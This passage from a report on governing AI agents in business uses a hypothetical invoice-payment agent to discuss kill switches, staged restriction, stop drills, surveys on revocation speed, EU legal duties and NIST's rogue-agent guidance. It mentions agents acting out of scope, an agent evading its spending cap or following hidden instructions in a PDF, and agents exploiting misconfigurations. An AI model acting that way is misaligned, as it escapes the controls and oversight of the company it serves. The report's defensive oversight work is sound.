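| Approval only | Prepare payments for a clerk to approve | €0 |
| Read-only | Match invoices to orders and report problems | €0 |
| No access | Nothing | €0 |

The middle stages have drawbacks too. If a careful check takes three minutes, one clerk can approve 160 invoices in an eight-hour day, so 240 of the usual 400 would have to wait. The company could release the urgent ones first.

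Staged restriction works well when staff know what has gone wrong. If the agent misreads invoices from one supplier, they can block that supplier and let the agent keep handling the others. In the first minutes of an incident they often don't know, so they may leave the agent with the power that is causing the harm. A restricted agent that can still send email could leak the supplier list. If an attacker has copied the agent's credentials, narrowing what the agent does won't affect the attacker.

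NHI Mgmt Group makes a stronger case against having a full stop as the only option than against having one at all. It calls the kill-switch model "structurally wrong" for agents inside business operations. This goes too far, because the last of its own proposed stages, no access, is a full stop.

A clerk who reasonably suspects a fault in the invoice agent should stop the agent first and then restore access in stages. An hour's halt delays about 50 invoices worth €30,000. Suppose this costs the company €500 in staff time and late fees. An hour of the fault would cost €720,000 if neither the spending cap nor any other circuit breaker stopped it. Stopping the agent is therefore worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above 500/720,000, or about 0.07%. Even if the company could recover 90% of the money, the threshold would be only about 0.7%.

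The decision could be different for a hospital, where an hour's delay may injure someone. NHI Mgmt Group notes that no universal standard exists for such cases, and says current guidance separates the decision to contain the agent from the decision about how to continue the service. The hospital could stop its agent and have staff take over the medicine orders, but only if it has kept enough people who know how to handle them. If nobody could take over, the hospital should fix that before relying on the agent.

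### Who may stop an agent, and who may restart it

A mistaken stop does the invoice company little harm, so any clerk in the accounts department could be allowed to stop payments. Restarting them is riskier and should require approval from both the agent's owner and a member of the security staff. The switch still has to check who is using it, or an outsider could halt the company's payments. It should also have a backup login method, because an outage in the company's main login system could otherwise lock out staff trying to stop the agent.

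Responsibility for making the switch work is separate from the clerk's authority. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security firm Illumio, gives that responsibility to the chief information security officer and holds the business leader who approved the agent's use accountable for the outcome. Under this division, the finance director would answer for the invoice agent's mistaken payments, and the security chief would answer for a kill switch that took ten minutes to work.

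Waiting for permission can be as costly as a slow switch. If the clerk must first reach the finance director and this takes ten minutes, the fault costs €120,000. The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives* advises organisations to settle in advance which protections act automatically, who can act without waiting, and which decisions stay with the person in charge of the service. The advice concerns outside attackers using automated tools, but it also applies to a company's own agent, which can do damage just as quickly.

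The company should also tell clerks that it won't penalise them for stopping the agent in good faith. Otherwise, a clerk who isn't sure may wait for more evidence, and the company will lose much of the benefit of letting clerks stop the agent.

### Practising the stop

A drill can reveal steps that the written plan omits. *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), a discussion exercise from the consultancy Synergetic Solutions, describes a fictional 35-person company that sells booking software to hotels. Its support agent, Harbor, starts reading and changing the records of customers not mentioned in the support ticket. Harbor's credential gives access to every customer's data and should have expired months earlier, but nobody had added it to the list of credentials to replace.

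The players have to act before they know whether Harbor has malfunctioned, an outsider has its credential, or a customer has typed a malicious instruction into a ticket. Ending Harbor's process would not stop an outsider who has the credential. Revoking the credential would help in all three cases, but it would also stop Harbor's legitimate work.

The invoice company can run a more realistic test with a simulated bank. The organiser makes a test copy of the agent pay 20 invoices a minute, then phones a clerk, pretending to be a confused supplier, and records the time from the call to the last payment the bank accepts. If that time is four minutes, the real fault would have cost €48,000 after the call.

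After stopping the agent, the testers should try to use its old token and wait to see whether any scheduled job restarts it. The FBI suggests repeating an everyday task after each test, such as a customer paying a bill, to confirm that the service still works. For agents with a dimmer switch, NHI Mgmt Group recommends changing the policy during a task and checking whether access narrows without breaking the process.

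### How quickly companies can stop their agents

Surveys from late 2026 suggest that many companies would do badly in such a drill. Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, surveyed 900 senior technology leaders in the UK and US. Only 6% said their organisation could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour, although 58% had needed to revoke an agent's access during a security incident, according to DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

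Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports more favourable results from a survey of 202 technology and security leaders that Enterprise Management Associates conducted for the security vendor Cequence. In that sample, 32.2% could detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes using automated controls, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work.

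These results are hard to reconcile. Blocking one action may be easier than revoking all of an agent's access, which could explain part of the gap. But the surveys also differ on agent identities. In Gravitee's, 17% of organisations gave every agent its own identity, while 54.5% of Cequence's respondents said they required and enforced this. The samples or the wording must have made a large difference, so neither survey reliably measures the exact share of companies that can stop an agent quickly. In both, however, most companies could not stop an agent within minutes.

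*Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security vendor Trellix, in which detection and response took 15 hours on average. That is nearly two working days for the invoice agent. The figure includes the time before anyone noticed a problem, which a faster kill switch would not shorten.

Delays occur partly because staff have to stop an agent in several places. The survey platform Gather surveyed 214 leaders for the company NewCore in November, and two-thirds said they could not cut off an agent in a single step. At most of their companies, agents could use the login of the person they worked for. Most also used three or more sign-in methods, so one agent could appear under different identities in different systems (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent governance has an off switch problem*).

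Companies that had named an owner for each of their agents were nearly three times as likely to have a single-step way to shut an agent off. This doesn't prove that naming owners caused the difference, since well-organised companies may do both. NewCore's chief executive recommends recording the owner in the system that issues the agent's credentials, and issuing none to an agent without an owner, which would at least let the clerk find out whom to call.

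Ordinary shutdowns can leave access open too. In the Cequence survey, companies had paused indefinitely or ended about 30% of their agent pilots. Mascellino reports that many of these pilots were never cleaned up, although they had credentials and access to live systems. An attacker could use the credentials of an agent that its owners believe they have switched off.

### Legal duties to be able to stop a system

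Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and that the system come to a halt in a safe state. Hemingway, who quotes the article, takes "safe state" to mean that the halt must not create new hazards. A hospital agent that lost power halfway through an order might therefore fail to meet this requirement, even though it stopped immediately.

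The article sets no time limit for a stop and requires only what is appropriate and proportionate. The invoice agent is probably not high-risk, so the duty wouldn't apply to it even after the postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect.

For years, EU financial law has imposed a more specific duty on investment firms that trade by algorithm. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires them to have a "kill functionality". In an emergency, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it is connected to. It must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Compliance staff need either direct access to the function or constant contact with someone who has it.

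This duty covers orders that have already left the firm's computers, which ending a process would not cancel. It can't reverse completed trades. The invoice company's equivalent would be an arrangement to cancel every payment the bank has accepted but not yet carried out.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. News outlets reported this as an agreement to build a "kill switch", but Hemingway points out that the published commitments never use the term. The commitments are voluntary, and they give a deployer no means of stopping an agent that is already running.

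### NIST's practices for rogue agents

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a guide to incidents in which agents act outside their operators' limits. Such agents are more commonly called rogue, as in Townsend's *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (2026). The guide sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting these incidents.

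The agencies advise organisations to build ways to rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity, and to run drills. They also advise designing controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations, which is another reason to keep the kill switch out of the agent's reach. Before restarting an agent, the organisation should verify and strengthen the measures that contain it.

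The guide is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say it may also apply to deployers. In its announcement, the NSA (2026) notes that incidents can happen after deployment and strongly encourages every organisation using such systems to adopt the practices.

The guide defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's policies or controls. If the invoice agent found its own way around the €2,000 limit, this could be a control incident. If it did so by following hidden instructions in a PDF, the agencies would regard the action as instructed and would not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. The clerk on the phone to the supplier can't tell these cases apart, so the kill switch should work the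 same way for both, and investigators can classify the incident later.

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises NIST's playbook for leaving victims dangerously exposed. The practices do call for operators to coordinate with affected parties and set up channels for outsiders to report incidents. But a supplier harmed by another company's agent cannot shut that agent down. It can block the agent from its systems and, if it can identify the operator, contact them. Staufer and colleagues' findings suggest that identifying the operator will often be difficult, since few of the agents they examined had published stable details that a website could use to recognise them.

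Responsibility for stopping an agent is also unclear when several firms help to run it. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), future work includes updating its general guide to cybersecurity incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. Until those responsibilities are clear, a company whose agent runs on a vendor's servers needs a contract that states who can stop the agent, how quickly, and whom to call at night.

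## The argument that clear governance makes deployment easier

The invoice company may need months to build all these controls before its agent can pay anyone. Regulators, consultants and software vendors often argue that the controls still speed up deployment, because people who would have blocked the agent accept it once they know its limits.

IMDA says organisations that manage the risks properly can adopt agents with greater confidence. NIST wants to accelerate adoption by showing how security standards reduce risk. The consultancy Bain describes governance as scaffolding that lets companies safely give agents more autonomy. Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026) makes the strongest claim, calling governance "the precondition" for deploying agents at scale.

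All four have something to gain. IMDA's job is to develop Singapore's digital industry as well as to regulate it, and NIST exists partly to make US industry more competitive. Bain sells advice, and Databricks sells a governance product called AI Gateway. They have more reason to publicise launches that controls helped than those that controls needlessly delayed, though this doesn't make them wrong.

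The argument has five premises:

1. Agent projects stall partly because particular people withhold their consent.
2. What these people fear is harm that controls can limit.
3. The controls do limit that harm, and these people can see that they do.
4. Once they see it, they consent.
5. The gain from their consent exceeds the cost and delay of the controls.

If one of these premises fails, the controls may still prevent enough losses to be worth having, but they probably won't make deployment faster.

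### Why agent projects stall

The best-known figure on stalled projects is a forecast by the research firm Gartner (2025), which predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Only the last of these reasons concerns governance, and a company might cancel a poorly controlled project because it went wrong rather than because anyone refused consent. Gartner published the forecast alongside a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but the poll covered how much their organisations had invested in agents, not cancellations.

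The forecast has more than a year to run, so nobody can check it yet. A Gartner analyst in Japan was still repeating it in August 2026, according to the trade publication DIGITAL X (2026). The abandoned pilots in the Cequence survey are a weak guide to its accuracy, because a pilot is easier to abandon than a full project.

In a newer forecast with a similar number, Gartner (2026) predicted in May that 40% of enterprises would demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps that they discovered only after an incident. This is a share of enterprises, not projects, so a company that shut down one of its 50 agents could count towards it.

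Projects also stall for reasons that have little to do with consent. A report covered in *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (Hale, 2026) found that over half of firms had abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. A spending cap wouldn't have saved those projects, but a review that required each team to state its agent's purpose might have helped, or at least ended the hopeless ones sooner.

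The best evidence that distrust holds agents back is Gartner's (2025) survey of 360 IT application leaders, conducted that May and June. Only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents. Gartner attributes this to concerns about whether organisations were ready and to a lack of trust in vendors' security, governance and protection against made-up answers.

However, 75% of the same leaders had piloted or deployed some kind of agent, or were doing so, while only 13% strongly agreed that they had the right governance in place. At least 62% had therefore gone ahead without strong confidence in their governance, although some may have been moderately confident. NIST likewise observed in 2026 that features and immediate value were taking priority over security in early deployments. Distrust seems to restrict the autonomy companies give their agents more than it deters them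 from using agents at all.

Too little restraint may also slow companies down. In November 2026, Gartner analysts called careless AI consumption the biggest drag on AI's momentum and advised chief information officers to apply the brakes (Martins, 2026, *Gartner says CIOs must apply the brakes on AI*).

### What each group fears

Security staff worry mostly about harm that controls are designed to limit. In Gartner's 2025 survey, 74% of IT leaders saw agents as a new way for attackers to get into their organisation. The invoice company's security chief might fear that a hijacked agent will send money to a fraudster, but the rule that the agent can pay only accounts on file removes much of that risk.

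Lawyers' concerns are harder to settle with software. A good log helps them defend a claim, but they can't use it to predict how a court will treat a promise that the agent made by email. It also won't get a vendor to accept liability for more than a month's fees.

Employees may fear being blamed for the agent's mistakes, and records of their workload and of what they saw can reduce that risk. Controls don't address the fear of losing their jobs. If a clerk needs five minutes to process an invoice by hand, 400 invoices a day take 33 hours, which is more than four full-time clerks can do. Once the agent takes over, approving the 40 larger payments takes two hours. Better controls reduce the company's need for the other clerks, so good governance could strengthen this fear.

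Many managers also expect agents to replace workers. Among the IT leaders in the same survey, 7% strongly agreed and another 29% somewhat agreed that this would happen within two to four years. A company that wants its clerks' support would have to offer them something besides controls on the agent, such as retraining or a promise not to dismiss anyone for a certain period.

Customers and suppliers rarely get to approve an agent, though they can take their business elsewhere. They may also want different controls than the company does. The €2,000 threshold protects the company's money but can make a supplier wait longer for payment. The supplier would probably gain more from the name of a person who can correct a mistake.

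When the EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect, a company won't be able to deploy such a system lawfully without human oversight and a way to stop it. These controls therefore make deployment possible, but they can't make a prohibited use lawful, and one company's gateway doesn't reduce the risk of thousands of firms relying on the same model.

Insurers are similarly concerned about many losses occurring at once. If a faulty model update cost 10,000 companies €45,000 each before their invoice agents' spending caps tripped, the losses would total €450 million. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims.

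General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so Verisk's exclusions may matter little to the invoice company. If its agent paid a fraudster, the company would probably claim on its crime or cyber policy. It should check in advance whether that policy covers a payment that no employee approved.

Other insurers have begun to sell cover for AI failures. In 2025 Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also launched that year, combines insurance for agents with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. A company that fails an audit can lose its cover, so its insurance depends directly on its controls. These products are too new to show whether audited agents lead to fewer claims.

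According to Gartner (2026), AI strategy miscalculation and AI-driven competitive displacement entered the top five emerging risks for enterprises in the third quarter. A gateway cannot show a board whether it has chosen the right strategy, and senior managers' fear of falling behind competitors may even push a company to deploy sooner, with fewer controls.

### Whether people can see the protection

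The tests of payment gateways and human approvers showed that the controls differ widely in how well they work. A security chief who hears only that the agent has "guardrails and human oversight" can't tell which kind of protection the company is getting.

Vendors' assurances don't seem to fill the gap. Only 19% of the leaders in Gartner's survey had high or complete trust in their vendor's ability to protect them from made-up answers. Staufer and colleagues found that developers publish little about their agents' safety, so many buyers would struggle to verify such assurances. In a 2024 Economist Impact survey cited by Databricks, 40% of respondents thought their own organisation's AI governance was not enough to ensure safety and compliance.

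A demonstration gives people more evidence that the controls work. Bain says an untested way of stopping an agent is "at best" a hope. The invoice company could invite its security chief to a kill-switch drill and show how much money left the simulated bank before the agent stopped. It could also report how many planted forgeries its approvers caught, even if they caught few.

Even accurate assurances can take a long time to convince people. When Houston Methodist, a US hospital group, used AI to find patterns in staff communications, a doctor assumed that its leaders were reading his messages. They weren't, but staff needed a year's experience with the system before they trusted that it left personal content alone. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) takes the case from an Amazon Web Services report based on interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations.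 The case is one executive's recollection, published by a company that sells AI services, but it suggests that a policy document alone may not convince staff by launch day.

### Consent and the power to adjust

The best experiments on whether control leads to acceptance involve forecasting programs. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen a program make mistakes prefer human forecasts, even when the program is more accurate. Their follow-up study tested a way to reduce this aversion.

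In the first experiment in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict how real US school students had ranked in a maths test. Participants learned nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They were told that a statistical model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentile points on average. One group had to choose between the model's exact forecasts and their own. Another group could use the model and adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, and another could use it and overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts.

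Being able to adjust the model made people much more willing to use it. Later experiments by other researchers found the same direction of effect:

| Experiment | Chose the algorithm when they couldn't adjust it | Chose the algorithm when they could |
|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, first experiment | 32% | 73% to 76% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, second experiment, 816 people | 47% | 70% |
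| Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, 280 people | 51.1% | 73.9% |
| Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, 292 people | 66% | 73% |

The effect in the last row may be smaller partly because participants faced a different choice. Sele and Chugunova offered advice from either an algorithm or another person, and told participants the two were equally accurate on average. In the other experiments, people who rejected the algorithm had to rely on their own judgment.

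Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether explaining the model would make people more likely to accept it. Participants predicted hourly bike rentals, and about half of them saw charts of how the model used the weather and the time of day. Of those who saw the charts, 63.9% accepted the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Still, letting clerks correct the invoice agent's matches may make them more willing to accept it than a presentation on how it works would.

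These results only partly support the argument. The participants were deciding whether to use a forecasting tool, with a small bonus at stake, while a security chief decides whether software may spend the company's money. The participants also had some control over the outcome. Clerks gain no such control when the security team sets a spending cap, and they may see the cap as one more rule.

People resist algorithms for reasons other than a lack of control. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites a review by Burton and colleagues that lists four: false expectations, weak incentives to use the algorithm, a poor fit with how people think, and different ideas of what makes a decision rational.

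Workers might also override an agent to protect their reputation. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which following or overriding an algorithm reveals something about a worker's ability. Less skilled workers would do better to follow the algorithm, but they sometimes override it to avoid looking unskilled. A clerk with this motive might reject the invoice agent's correct matches however safe the agent was. The company could reduce this incentive by judging clerks on the accuracy of the final payments instead of how often they disagree with the agent.

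A deployment may also need several people's consent. If the security chief, the lawyer, the finance director and the auditor can each block the agent, and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all four agree is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If the security chief were certain to agree, the chance would rise only to about 51%.

### Delay, cost and MSD's faster routes

Controls that slow deployment may lead people to avoid them. Markovic reports that some organisations in the AWS interviews still use review processes designed for six-month IT programmes. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking, and policy is, in the report's words, "pushing it underground". Gartner also warns that excessive restrictions on simple agents slow delivery and encourage staff to build agents in secret. Trying to monitor all agents equally can therefore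 leave an organisation with more unmonitored ones.

One remedy is to match the review to the risk. The drug maker MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sorts its agents into five levels of agency, according to IMDA's case study. It takes into account what an agent may do, what data it can use and how closely people oversee it. Agents at the lower levels get a quick, light review. Those in the middle go through an established AI impact assessment, and those at the higher levels go to the company's systems architects and are tested where appropriate.

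MSD uses agents to help produce clinical trial protocols and reduce the work of clinical documentation and quality review. By default, it confines agents built into a vendor's software to that vendor's platform, because they may not have been fully tested with other systems. Staff can still use an approved agent where its vendor tested it, without waiting for MSD to check every possible connection.

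Separate review routes save more time when more agents qualify for the fast one. Suppose 60% of a company's proposed agents need two days of review, 30% need 15 days and 10% need 40. The average is 9.7 days, compared with 40 if every agent gets the full review. These figures are invented, because the case study gives no review times, numbers of agents or incident rates. It describes how a large company tries to make governance fast but doesn't report how much time this saves.

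MSD is adding enforceable rules at its AI gateway and won't enable the highest levels of autonomy until they are in place. The invoice agent would presumably also face a long review, because it makes most of its payments without approval. A version that only matched invoices to orders could start much sooner and give staff evidence about its accuracy.

Teams may also be tempted to understate what their agents do in order to use the fast route. The company can discourage this by basing each agent's permissions on its classification. If a team registers its agent as read-only, the gateway blocks every change the agent attempts, so the team gains nothing from a false description.

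Bain recommends placing a risk specialist in each priority team and involving the independent risk staff early, so that they already know the agent when they decide whether to approve it. This could prevent a late redesign. If the invoice company's lawyer learns only in the final week that the agent emails suppliers freely, the company may have to rebuild the mailbox tool and repeat its tests.

Whether the controls repay their cost through consent depends largely on how likely people were to agree without them. Suppose the invoice agent would save €12,000 a month. The controls take three months and €40,000 to build, then cost €2,000 a month to run. With them, there is an 80% chance that everyone will consent. Without them, the agent could start immediately, but the chance of consent is *q*. The expected gains over two years are:

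*with controls: 0.8 × 21 × €10,000 − €40,000 = €128,000*

*without controls: q × 24 × €12,000 = q × €288,000*

The controls pay for themselves through consent alone if *q* is below about 44%. If everyone would have agreed either way, the controls cost the company €118,000 over the two years. The company might still want them to prevent losses rather than to speed up the launch, because the software fault in the circuit-breaker example would lose that much in about ten minutes.

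### What the data on governance tools can prove

The most striking evidence for this argument is Databricks' finding that companies using AI governance tools put over 12 times more AI projects into production. The finding comes from Databricks' records of how more than 20,000 customer organisations used its products, mostly between November 2024 and October 2025.

The comparison doesn't show that the tools caused the difference. A large company with 24 projects in production is likely to buy a governance tool, and a small one with two projects may not. That difference in size alone would produce a twelvefold gap. A company might also buy the tool because it already has many projects to manage. Databricks describes no adjustment for company size or experience, and it counts AI projects in general, not just agents.

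SiliconANGLE (2026) calls the link a correlation and notes that the data aren't statistically representative of all enterprises. A fairer test would give the tool to randomly chosen teams within one company, then compare how long teams with and without it took to launch their agents and how many incidents followed. Counting incidents matters because a tool could speed up launches by making weak agents look safe.

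### Reassurance without protection

The forecasting experiments also suggest that a company could get people to accept a bad agent by giving them a token amount of control over it. In the second experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, 71% of people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by 10 points, and 68% did so when they could adjust them by only two. This did no harm in the experiment, because the model was usually better than the people, and using it made them more accurate.

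Sele and Chugunova found that letting people adjust an algorithm's recommendations could raise their confidence without improving their decisions. Participants who could make adjustments rated their confidence at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for those who couldn't. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to change the recommendations with the largest errors, and tended to make smaller corrections when they did. A large majority of participants nevertheless believed that a person should almost always monitor algorithmic decisions.

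Bad advice can also affect the person who is supposed to catch it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants in simulated criminal cases with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice swayed their judgments, particularly when they saw it before deciding for themselves. For a disputed €6,000 invoice, the company could have the approver record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, though this would take too long for routine payments.

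Gartner warns that human approval can weaken under time pressure and create "a false sense of safety". Supporters of clear governance can reply that companies should therefore test the controls and publish the results, rather than hide the controls from the people they are meant to reassure. This reply is sound if consent to deployment depends on the results. The invoice company might tell its security chief that approvers caught only six of 20 planted forgeries. If the chief would approve the agent as readily as if they had caught 19, the approval checkpoint is reassuring people regardless of how well it works.

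### Taking more risk because the controls exist

People who feel protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that US car safety rules had saved few lives overall because drivers responded by driving less carefully. But in a 2003 study, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat belts reduced deaths and found no significant sign that they made drivers more careless.

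The invoice company could undo its own protection more deliberately. Suppose new checks halve the chance that a forged invoice gets through, and the finance director responds by raising the limit for unapproved payments from €2,000 to €10,000. If forgers always ask for the largest amount that needs no approval, the expected loss per forgery becomes 2.5 times what it was.

Raising the limit can be reasonable. Controls exist partly to let a company do things that would be reckless without them, and the higher limit might save enough staff time to justify the larger loss. Bain argues that decisions to give an agent more autonomy should depend on demonstrated performance rather than launch deadlines or business pressure. The director should therefore use tests at the new €10,000 limit to compare the likely losses with the hours saved.

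### When the answer should be no

Some people who resist an agent are right, and treating their refusal as an obstacle can lead a company to deploy something it shouldn't. IMDA says that not every use suits an agent and that a fixed workflow may serve some tasks better. It also points out that some risk always remains after a company adds controls, and that the company must decide whether it can accept that risk.

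Suppose a manager proposes letting the invoice agent change suppliers' bank details after all. Staff make five such changes a day at ten minutes each, so the agent would save at most 50 minutes a day. One forged request could redirect every later payment to a supplier until someone noticed. The company could have a clerk phone the supplier before each change, but the clerk would then still be doing most of the work. The sensible decision is to refuse, even if the agent's other controls work perfectly.

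Counting projects in production, as Databricks does, makes such a refusal look like a failure of governance. A company could instead record which proposals it rejected or narrowed and why, then check later whether those decisions were sound. It can reconsider a decision if similar agents have worked well elsewhere.

Bain says companies move faster when legal, risk and compliance staff help solve problems instead of vetoing projects. Helping a team fix its agent early is useful, but a specialist who has worked with the team for six months may find it hard to tell them the agent shouldn't launch. Someone outside the team still needs the authority to block the launch, and a manager whose bonus depends on it shouldn't be able to overrule that person.
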